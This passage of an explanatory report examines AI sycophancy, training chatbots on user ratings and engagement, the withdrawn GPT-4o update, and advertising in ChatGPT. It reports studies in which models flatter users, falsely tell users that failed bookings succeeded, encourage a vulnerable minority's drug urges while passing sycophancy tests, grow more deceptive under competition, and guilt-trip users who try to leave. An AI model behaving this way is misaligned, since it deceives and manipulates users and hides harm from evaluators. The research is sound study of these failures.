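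People who used the sycophantic assistant felt better understood from the beginning than those who used the neutral one. That feeling also grew faster over the three weeks, although the assistant remembered nothing between sessions. Users of the sycophantic assistant also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends or family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale.

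They were also a little less satisfied with their real-life social contacts, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers link this to a shrinking gap between how well people felt understood by the assistant and how well they felt understood by other people.

Three weeks of uncritical advice did not put people off. This is some evidence against the defenders' view that users will gradually move to the assistant that gets things right, but three weeks is a short time in which to find out whether a decision such as ending a friendship was wise.

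The sycophantic assistant did not make users more certain of their views than the neutral one did, or lead them to rate themselves further above the average person. Rathje and colleagues did find such inflated self-ratings immediately after a political chat. The effect may fade quickly, or winning a political argument may raise people's opinion of their own intelligence more than reassurance about an everyday choice, such as skipping the gym.

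Noshin and colleagues describe ChatGPT users who lost motivation and began to question whether their work was any good after realising that their confidence rested on flattery.

### Whether default models already agree as much as people like

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models are already near users' "bliss point". Comparing the less and more agreeable options across the experiments gives this some support.

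| Study | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Chatbot that disapproved of the user | Chatbot about as approving as GPT-4o and GPT-5 | The more agreeable one, by 13% on likelihood of return |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective version | Default GPT-5.4-mini | The default, by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 5 |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral and challenging assistants | Assistant told to affirm the user | The affirming one, which 54.6% chose |
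| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to build the user's confidence | The ordinary one, by 1.5 percentage points |
| Naveed and Fain | Default GPT-5.4-mini | Two sycophantic versions | No clear difference |

People rate an assistant lower if it agrees with them less than ordinary products do, but they don't rate it higher if it agrees more. The studies contradict each other much less than their titles suggest.

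Conlon and Schwardmann tested only two levels of sycophancy, with 62% and 77% of considerations supporting the user, and people liked them almost equally. This does not show that the default is exactly the level people like most. If approval falls at the same rate on both sides of the ideal level, that level is roughly halfway between the two tested, at about 70%. A company could then still gain by flattering people slightly more than it does now.

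A rough calculation also counts against a symmetrical peak at the default. Suppose that the ideal is 62% and that approval falls with the square of the distance from it. The more sycophantic chatbot was 15 points above the ideal and scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness. Perfectly balanced advice, 12 points below the ideal, should then score 0.07 × (12/15)² lower, which is less than 0.05 points. But Naveed and Fain's objective version, which was close to balanced on their opinion questions, scored 0.64 points below the default for satisfaction. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scales were different, but the observed drop is more than ten times the predicted one.

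The curve may instead rise and then level off, so that people dislike too little agreement but barely notice too much. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit this fairly well. Respect was about the same for the default and both sycophantic versions, even though accuracy under pressure fell from 60% to 9%. If people's preferences work like this, a company neither gains nor loses by adding flattery, at least until the mistakes are discovered.

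If approval levels off as flattery increases, and the default is well past that point, its maker could remove some of the flattery without losing any approval. The levelling-off point probably lies between the objective version, which matched the user's view on 55% of one set of opinion questions, and the default, which matched it on 72%. Testing a version at about 63% would have been informative, but Naveed and Fain's experiment included none between the two.

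Some evidence suggests that people like more flattery than the default provides, at least at first. The Claude conversations with the most potential to mislead got better ratings than average, and OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update looked favourable before the company withdrew the update. Neither result isolates the effect of flattery, because the Claude finding is only a correlation and the GPT-4o update also changed other things about the model.

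The bliss point must also vary between people. If the average rating barely changes when a chatbot becomes more sycophantic, it could be that one group likes the change and another dislikes it. This is quite likely, since 45% turned down the affirming assistant. A product that adapts to each user could please both groups by giving more criticism to people who value it and more praise to those who enjoy it. Its average rating would rise, and the users who most enjoy praise would hear the least criticism.

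## How usage figures and user ratings shape the product

Users' preference for agreement affects an AI product only if the company acts on it. Companies do this by using usage figures and user ratings to choose between versions of a model, and sometimes to train one.

### From a growth target to a reply

A company that wants more revenue will often set a target for a usage figure such as daily active users. Engineers can't easily train a model on that figure. If a user gets thirty replies on Wednesday and comes back on Thursday, nobody knows which reply, if any, brought her back. So engineers look for something users do right after a single reply that tends to correlate with coming back later, and use it as a reward signal.

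Engineers at Meta have published each step of this process. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first checked which reactions to the Meta AI chatbot correlated with retention. New users whose rate of giving heart emojis on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and also keep using it, so the hearts may not have caused anyone to stay. The engineers chose hearts anyway and trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

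What a model learns from such a mixture depends on the weights, as in the earlier example of accuracy and popularity. In another invented example, each reply's total is a weighted average of a main signal, which experts designed to measure quality, and the reply's chance of a thumbs-up. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total once thumbs-up carries more than a quarter of the weight.

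| Weight on thumbs-up | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Now suppose that thumbs-up ratings start with 10% of the weight, and two teams each propose adding 10 percentage points. Each team tests its change alone, at 20%, and finds that the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one. When the company combines the changes, thumbs-up ratings carry 30% of the weight and training favours flattery, a result that neither team saw in its own test.

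Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same. They then ran an A/B test in a real product, with at least a million user prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
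| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The test didn't measure whether more people came back.

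The engineers trained the model on heart reactions because hearts correlated with retention, but this unintentionally taught it to say goodbye often and cut conversations short. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In one case, the model replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

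Ratings can influence a product even when engineers don't train on them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate at which users gave hearts correlated closely with the actual rate (0.95). Han and colleagues suggest using these predictions, together with checks on helpfulness and accuracy, to block any release that would get fewer hearts. They caution that hearts mainly reflect a positive tone. Correct refusals also sometimes got low predicted rates, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down.

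### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-known case of user ratings changing a model for the worse. One account of it comes from the company and another from employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that engineers had prepared several changes to GPT-4o that each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the two teams in the invented example, though OpenAI didn't disclose its weights. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on "short-term feedback".

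Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful through A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and a member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

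OpenAI describes the same stage more mildly. It wrote that some expert testers found the model "slightly off", but that their concerns were more about tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, the automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI says it decided to launch because of those users' reactions, and that this was "the wrong call".

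In both accounts, then, the user data outweighed the testers' unease, but the accounts differ on two points relevant to motive. First, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests track, yet it wrote that users liked the update without mentioning that they came back more often. Second, if a team had opened a channel about sycophancy before the launch, someone had already identified the problem. The accounts can be reconciled on the second point if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and never recorded it as a test finding. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months later, still listed as open questions who had authorised the release and what the company knew beforehand.

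OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day. The system prompt may also have been part of the cause. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

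Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored GG, a version from late March, and that Sam Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates being too sycophantic covered GG as well. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it may have been, compared with HH. The reporters say the company kept GG to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. So OpenAI accepted some flattery to get a more capable model, which neither the critics nor the defenders would quite predict. Allan Brooks started his conversations with ChatGPT in May, after the rollback.

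### User signals since the rollback

After the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Most of what is known about its actions since then comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If people who use ChatGPT in a given week open it on three days on average, a 5% increase requires each of them to open it on only one extra day about every seven weeks. Better answers, a friendlier tone or a well-timed notification could each achieve that, and the target gives staff no reason to prefer one over another.

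The Information reported in *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* that about 630 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees had previously worked at Meta. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook, told staff at her first company-wide meeting that she wasn't interested in repeating her time there. The hiring figures are weak evidence, since people who have worked on an addictive product may be the most eager to avoid making another. The Information also made a more serious claim, summarised in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the late stage of training that shapes how a model deals with users. The reported aim was for people to log in daily rather than weekly, and some employees objected.

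On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning data such as one-click ratings, according to a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, 2025). He also wrote that OpenAI should top user-voted leaderboards like LM Arena (Tangermann, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*).

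People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and that engineers trained the model on the results. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Schechner and colleagues report that early versions trained heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

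If this is right, the signals made ChatGPT more popular without making it much more capable. The Journal also reports that the signals significantly raised daily active users on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects. He could be right. Users comparing two responses side by side may vote for a clearer explanation as well as for a compliment, and "better use" could include better safeguards. There is also no good evidence that OpenAI's models became more flattering after the memo, and Conlon and Schwardmann's 2026 tests found no clear upward trend in flattery across the industry.

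It is also unclear how much the push helped growth. In February 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder, which gave the last official figure as 800 million weekly users. At that rate ChatGPT would have passed a billion within three months. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that it missed the target. Seven months after that deadline, ChatGPT was still only approaching a billion, according to Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. Growth must have slowed, and new models and competition from Google also affected it, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much the user signals contributed.

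### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Companion apps were training chatbots for engagement before ChatGPT's ratings caused any trouble. The makers of one such app, Chai, published their method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). The chatbot drafted four replies at each turn, and a second model predicted how users would react and picked the reply likely to get the best reaction. Conversations were up to 70% longer on average with this method than without it.

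A thirty-day A/B test also compared three versions of the second model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking the chatbot to try again, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the model selected for | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
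| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that users didn't want to replace barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as selecting replies that kept users talking. This gives defenders of the industry some support, because even on an app that people use for entertainment, avoiding bad replies seems to have kept more users than prolonging the chat. But users may ask for another reply because the first was incoherent or because it wasn't what they wanted to hear, so whether they accept a reply isn't a pure measure of its quality.

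Irvine and colleagues hoped to build a "fly-wheel", in which conversations with each new model would provide the data to train the next. Meta has since built something similar for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of models, with reward models that estimate engagement metrics directly. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models beat the baseline in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in the "breadth" of engagement and 19.4% in its "depth", which presumably refer to how many people chatted and how much. The models also became much better at following instructions. A seven-day test can't show whether users were glad a month later that they had chatted more.

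More engagement can also be good for the user. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) trains models to draw people out in conversations meant to give emotional support or persuade them to do good. It is hard to comfort someone who gives only one-word answers. The problem arises when a model has an easier way to win approval than by helping.

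In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

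In another scenario, users told an AI therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs again. When only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging them to act on these urges, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety training improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour.

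An A/B test would also miss the problem, because a 2% minority who loved their harmful replies would raise the average rating slightly. Even a small minority can be many people. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. But the experiment used only simulated users, which Williams and colleagues wrote to reward bad behaviour. It shows that training on user ratings can produce a model that identifies and exploits a vulnerable minority, if one exists and can be recognised from its conversations. It doesn't show how often real ratings have this effect.

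El and Zou (2025) studied competition more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences with product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. They trained the models on the winning messages, and in one method they also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each message. The trained models won more often, but in most cases they also misled more, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

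The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show these figures come from two different training methods. The Llama version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also come from two different models. The absolute increases are smaller than the percentages suggest. In the 14.0% rise, misleading product descriptions went from 2.3% to 2.6% of the total. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

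Models didn't always become more deceptive as they became more successful. Llama's social media posts became more popular while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's product descriptions became more misleading but won hardly any more sales. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gains in persuasion weren't limited to simulated customers. El and Zou's experiment supports the view that competition can make models less honest without anyone asking for it, but not that it always does.

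### Notifications, offers and goodbyes

Companies can also raise their usage figures through features that need no training. An app can message users first, end its replies with an offer to do more, or send users a yearly recap of how much they have used it. These features can be useful: a traveller may be glad of a reminder about her visa, and someone who asked for a recipe may well want the shopping list. But someone who opens the app only to clear a notification still counts as a daily active user. A rise in daily users after a company adds notifications is therefore poor evidence that the assistant has become more useful.

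ChatGPT often follows its reply to a single request with several suggestions for what to do next, which The Decoder calls a standard engagement tactic. Some users have complained that these suggestions read like teasers for a common mistake or little-known trick that ChatGPT will reveal if they say yes. By contrast, Meta's chatbots trained on users' heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions. The models would probably have asked more if engineers had rewarded them for the number of messages users sent.

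The most detailed evidence on such tactics comes from how companion chatbots respond when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the service, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The researchers then said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six companion apps and classified the replies. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinted at something worth staying for. Others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

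| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Although the abstract describes "real farewells", only the replies came from the real apps; GPT-4o played the users, and the goodbyes came from a prepared list.

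De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that the designers' intentions matter. That is plausible, but the apps differ in other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a possessive vampire will probably object to a goodbye whatever the company wants. Chai also fits poorly with an explanation based on intent, because it had published a method for lengthening conversations but had the lowest rate of the five apps other than Flourish.

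An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye, to which Jessie's answer varied. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who got the answer "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The abstract reports this as an increase of up to 14 times. For the other tactics, the averages were between 0.9 and 1.6 messages.

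Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger partly explained the extra messages for every tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user again said they were leaving. Many were being polite. Replies such as "I'm leaving now" and "Are you threatening me?" count as extra messages in the usage figures.

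In a further experiment, participants said the manipulative replies would make them more likely to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. Nobody checked whether they later did so. But Chai's thirty-day test also found that longer conversations were a poor predictor of retention. A company that measures success by messages sent may drive users away, as easily through a feature as through a reward signal.

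### Motive and mismeasurement

The clearest case of mismeasurement is Meta's chatbot saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. A company that wants people to return has no reason to want that. The model did it because the signal was a flawed measure of what the engineers cared about. A model can learn to flatter in the same way, and OpenAI's explanation of how HH became sycophantic is believable.

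But flattery affects the usage figures differently from the goodbyes. Han and colleagues could see that the goodbyes were a fault, and treated them as a limit on how heavily to weight hearts. HH brought people back more often, so the figures that might have exposed its flattery made HH look better. Companies are more likely to look for the cause when a number falls than when it rises. Over time, this will remove the accidental behaviours that put users off and keep the ones that please them. Mismeasurement can introduce flattery into a model, and commercial incentives help explain why it stays.

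This also means the launch of HH isn't strong evidence of bad intent. OpenAI had good test scores, happy users and a few uneasy staff, and many companies would have launched it. OpenAI's decisions after it understood the problem are better evidence, but they are mixed. It released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, but by October it had a target for daily users. In December, if the Journal is right, its chief executive asked for better use of the same kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

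OpenAI also had a reason to distrust usage as a measure of benefit. Before the April update, its safety researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study shows that a rise in usage doesn't necessarily mean people are better off, but heavy use may not have caused the worse outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

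The critics predicted that usage figures would usually outweigh warnings about flattery when the two conflicted. That happened in April 2025 but not, at least for a while, in August. In the December memo, OpenAI again seems to favour the figures, but without the weights or the test results, nobody outside the company can tell whether it heeded the warnings when it carried the memo out. A documented case of OpenAI holding back a model that did well in its A/B tests, as it has promised to do when testers object, would be strong evidence against the critics.

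## Whether it matters how the company is paid

When OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it sold subscriptions and access to its models but no advertising. Subscriptions alone are evidently not enough to keep an assistant candid, though they may work better than other kinds of revenue, which reward different behavior. An extra hour of use can even lose a company money, because every answer costs money to generate.

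### What each source of revenue rewards

| Source of revenue | An extra hour of use | Who judges quality | When errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Costs the company money | The user, at each renewal | When the user notices, which may be never |
| Advertising | Earns money if the ads bring in more than the answers cost | Users, by coming back, and advertisers, by their sales | Weak ads within weeks, wrong answers perhaps never |
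| Charge per use | Earns money | Whoever pays the bill | Within minutes if code crashes, after months if its design is bad |
| Enterprise contract | Costs money at a fixed price per employee, earns it if the contract charges for use | Managers, who may seldom use the product | When someone checks the work, or when the contract comes up for renewal |

Suppose a user sends 30 messages in an extra hour, and each costs the company one cent to answer. On a flat subscription, the company loses 30 cents on that hour. If it charges two cents a message, it makes a profit of 30 cents.

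If a company earns its money from advertising, its profit from an hour of chat depends on how many ads it shows. In the first American test of ChatGPT ads, media buyers were quoted about $60 per 1,000 views, or six cents a view, according to Search Engine Journal. If an hour has 30 replies and costs the company 30 cents, an ad under one reply in ten brings in 18 cents, for a loss of 12 cents. An ad under one reply in four brings in 45 cents, for a profit of 15 cents. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, reports roughly that rate for commercial questions in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. An advertising business therefore has more to gain from an hour of shopping questions than from an hour of algebra.

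A flat subscription works more like a gym membership. The most profitable member pays every month and rarely turns up, but she has to keep believing that the membership is worth it. In a consumer survey by the consultancy Recon Analytics, 71% of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after six months, which is equivalent to losing about 5.5% a month.

If 1,000 people start paying $20 a month and warmer praise raises the share still subscribed in the sixth month from 71% to 73%, the company has 20 more customers and $400 more revenue that month. An extra hour of use by each of the 730 who stayed would cost it $219. So under a flat fee, a company can profit from making users feel competent even where it does not profit from the time they spend. The flat fee may also give it a reason to favour praise over real help, because generating a compliment takes much less computing than properly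 checking a long contract.

A product that flatters its users may also sell well to employers. A manager who buys 500 licences may know only that employees say they like the product, and employees will say so if it makes them feel capable. In the same survey, six-month retention was 92% for Microsoft's Copilot and 74% for Claude and Gemini. One possible reason is that Microsoft sells Copilot together with office software that people would keep anyway, in which case the figure is weak evidence of how good the assistant is.

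### Advertising in ChatGPT

In October 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. On 31 August the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached revenue of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, and that tens of thousands of advertisers were buying them.

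That is only about a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who used ChatGPT every week. The average understates the value of an American free user, because it includes paying customers who see no ads and countries where ads had barely started. Even so, Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year, so in late August keeping one Go subscriber was worth far more to OpenAI than showing ads to one average user.

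ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, but not to users on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plans. When the test began, people on the Free plan could also turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). That exchange fits the arithmetic above, because a free user who sees no ads costs the company money and brings in none.

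OpenAI first matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to before. By the end of August it was using the current topic but not past chats or memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). If that applies everywhere, OpenAI has narrowed its targeting since the launch.

Advertisers pay per view or per click, and compete in what *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose someone asks about commuting by bicycle. A bank bids $2.00 a click with a relevance of 0.5 and scores 1.00, and a bicycle shop bids $1.50 with a relevance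 of 0.8 and scores 1.20. The shop wins and pays $1.25 a click (1.00 / 0.8).

An auction like this works better when the company knows more about what the user wants. A person who mentions her budget, her route and her bad knee is easier to match with a seller than someone who types "bike". According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI uses a custom language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation. The company therefore has a reason to ask users for such details, though a good adviser would ask some of the same questions.

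In October OpenAI also announced a test of larger, visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). In the same announcement, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI expanded the tools that show businesses what effect their ads have.

Those tools matter because the ads seem to be poor value so far. Online shops earn $0.89 from each visit that a ChatGPT ad sends them, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad (Rijo, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, 2026). A click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads, but the only advertiser whose price is known paid $1.72. If that price is typical, OpenAI will have to cut its prices or make its ads sell more. Better matching could increase sales, but placing ads closer to the answer probably would too.

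### What OpenAI has promised, and who sees the ads

OpenAI promises that ads will never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it will label them and keep them separate, and that it will always offer a paid plan without them. It also says it does not optimise for time spent. Outside evidence from SE Ranking on the answers is encouraging: in 96% of placements, the advertiser wasn't among the sources ChatGPT cited. This is only a rough check, since an answer could favour a product without citing its maker, and an advertiser could deserve a citation.

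The rules on where ads may appear have changed more. In January OpenAI said that during the test it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare questions in ChatGPT, compared with under 3% in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. OpenAI's promise covered only the test, so it didn't break its word, but the restriction on ads lasted only about half a year.

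*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), describes who gets these ads. Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and a fourth researcher, Ro Encarnación, had set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial make-up. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

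Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an account from an area $50,000 richer had about 36% of the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They don't know what caused the income pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences in conversation topics.

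The pattern is relevant to flattery because richer people can also pay to avoid ads. If advertising makes answers worse, people with less money will probably be affected first.

### Critics of the ads and the reply

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, doesn't object to advertising as such. In her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (title given in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026), she expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worries that later ones won't. Facebook also began with strong promises about data and weakened them under pressure from its advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

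Hitzig thinks the stakes are higher with ChatGPT because people have told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Flattery makes this worse, since people who feel understood tend to say more. The experiments on sycophancy didn't test whether such people also buy more.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), John Battelle, a journalist who wrote an early history of Google, makes a similar point about the wording of the promises. He thought the first ads looked harmless, much like Google's 25 years ago and Facebook's in 2012. But he noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. The October format is the kind of expansion he predicted, though it doesn't break any of the promises.

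*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, argues instead that advertising gives the developer a second customer with more money than the first. It predicts that the company will gradually shift from improving the tool for its users to making its users more valuable to advertisers. For now the figures suggest otherwise, because subscriptions bring OpenAI much more money per user than ads do. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to a CNBC source, OpenAI expects ads to make up less than half of its revenue in the long run. A company that earned 40% of its revenue from ads would fit that forecast and still find its advertisers very hard to ignore.

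OpenAI replies that the alternative to ads is less AI for people who can't or won't pay. AIChief reports that when Anthropic mocked chatbot ads on television, Altman answered that "access creates agency" and accused Anthropic of making an expensive product for "rich people". He is right that many people don't want to pay. In Recon Analytics' survey, the share of casual free users who said they would never pay for an assistant rose from 29% in the second quarter of 2025 to 37% a year later.

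*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) gives Altman's reply some support. It presents an economic model of a monopoly that chooses how good its answers are, how many ads to show and what to charge. In the model, ads annoy users or make answers less useful, but better answers make the ads more valuable, so the company has a reason to spend some of its advertising revenue on quality. Some people who would get nothing from a subscription-only company get a useful free service.

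Others lose, including people who never see an ad. Ads make the middle plans less attractive, so customers on the best plan have a worse alternative, and the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues also find that consumers as a whole can do best under a moderate cap on ads, which leaves enough revenue to pay for free service and limits how much the ads worsen it. Their model is of a monopoly, so customers in it have no rival to switch to. It also leaves out flattery, so it can't be used to determine whether an ad-funded company would spend its money on better answers or on more pleasing ones.

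OpenAI's early figures don't settle the question either. In March the company reported that ads in ChatGPT had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a product as advertising made people trust the AI less, because the AI seemed less neutral. But people in that experiment had asked for the product, whereas ChatGPT's ads appeared below the answer, and users may forgive those more easily.

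Hitzig suggests other ways to pay for free access or control the use of data. Business customers could subsidise everyone else, an independent body could have real power over how companies use personal data, or users could pool their data in cooperatives modelled on Swiss ones.

### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

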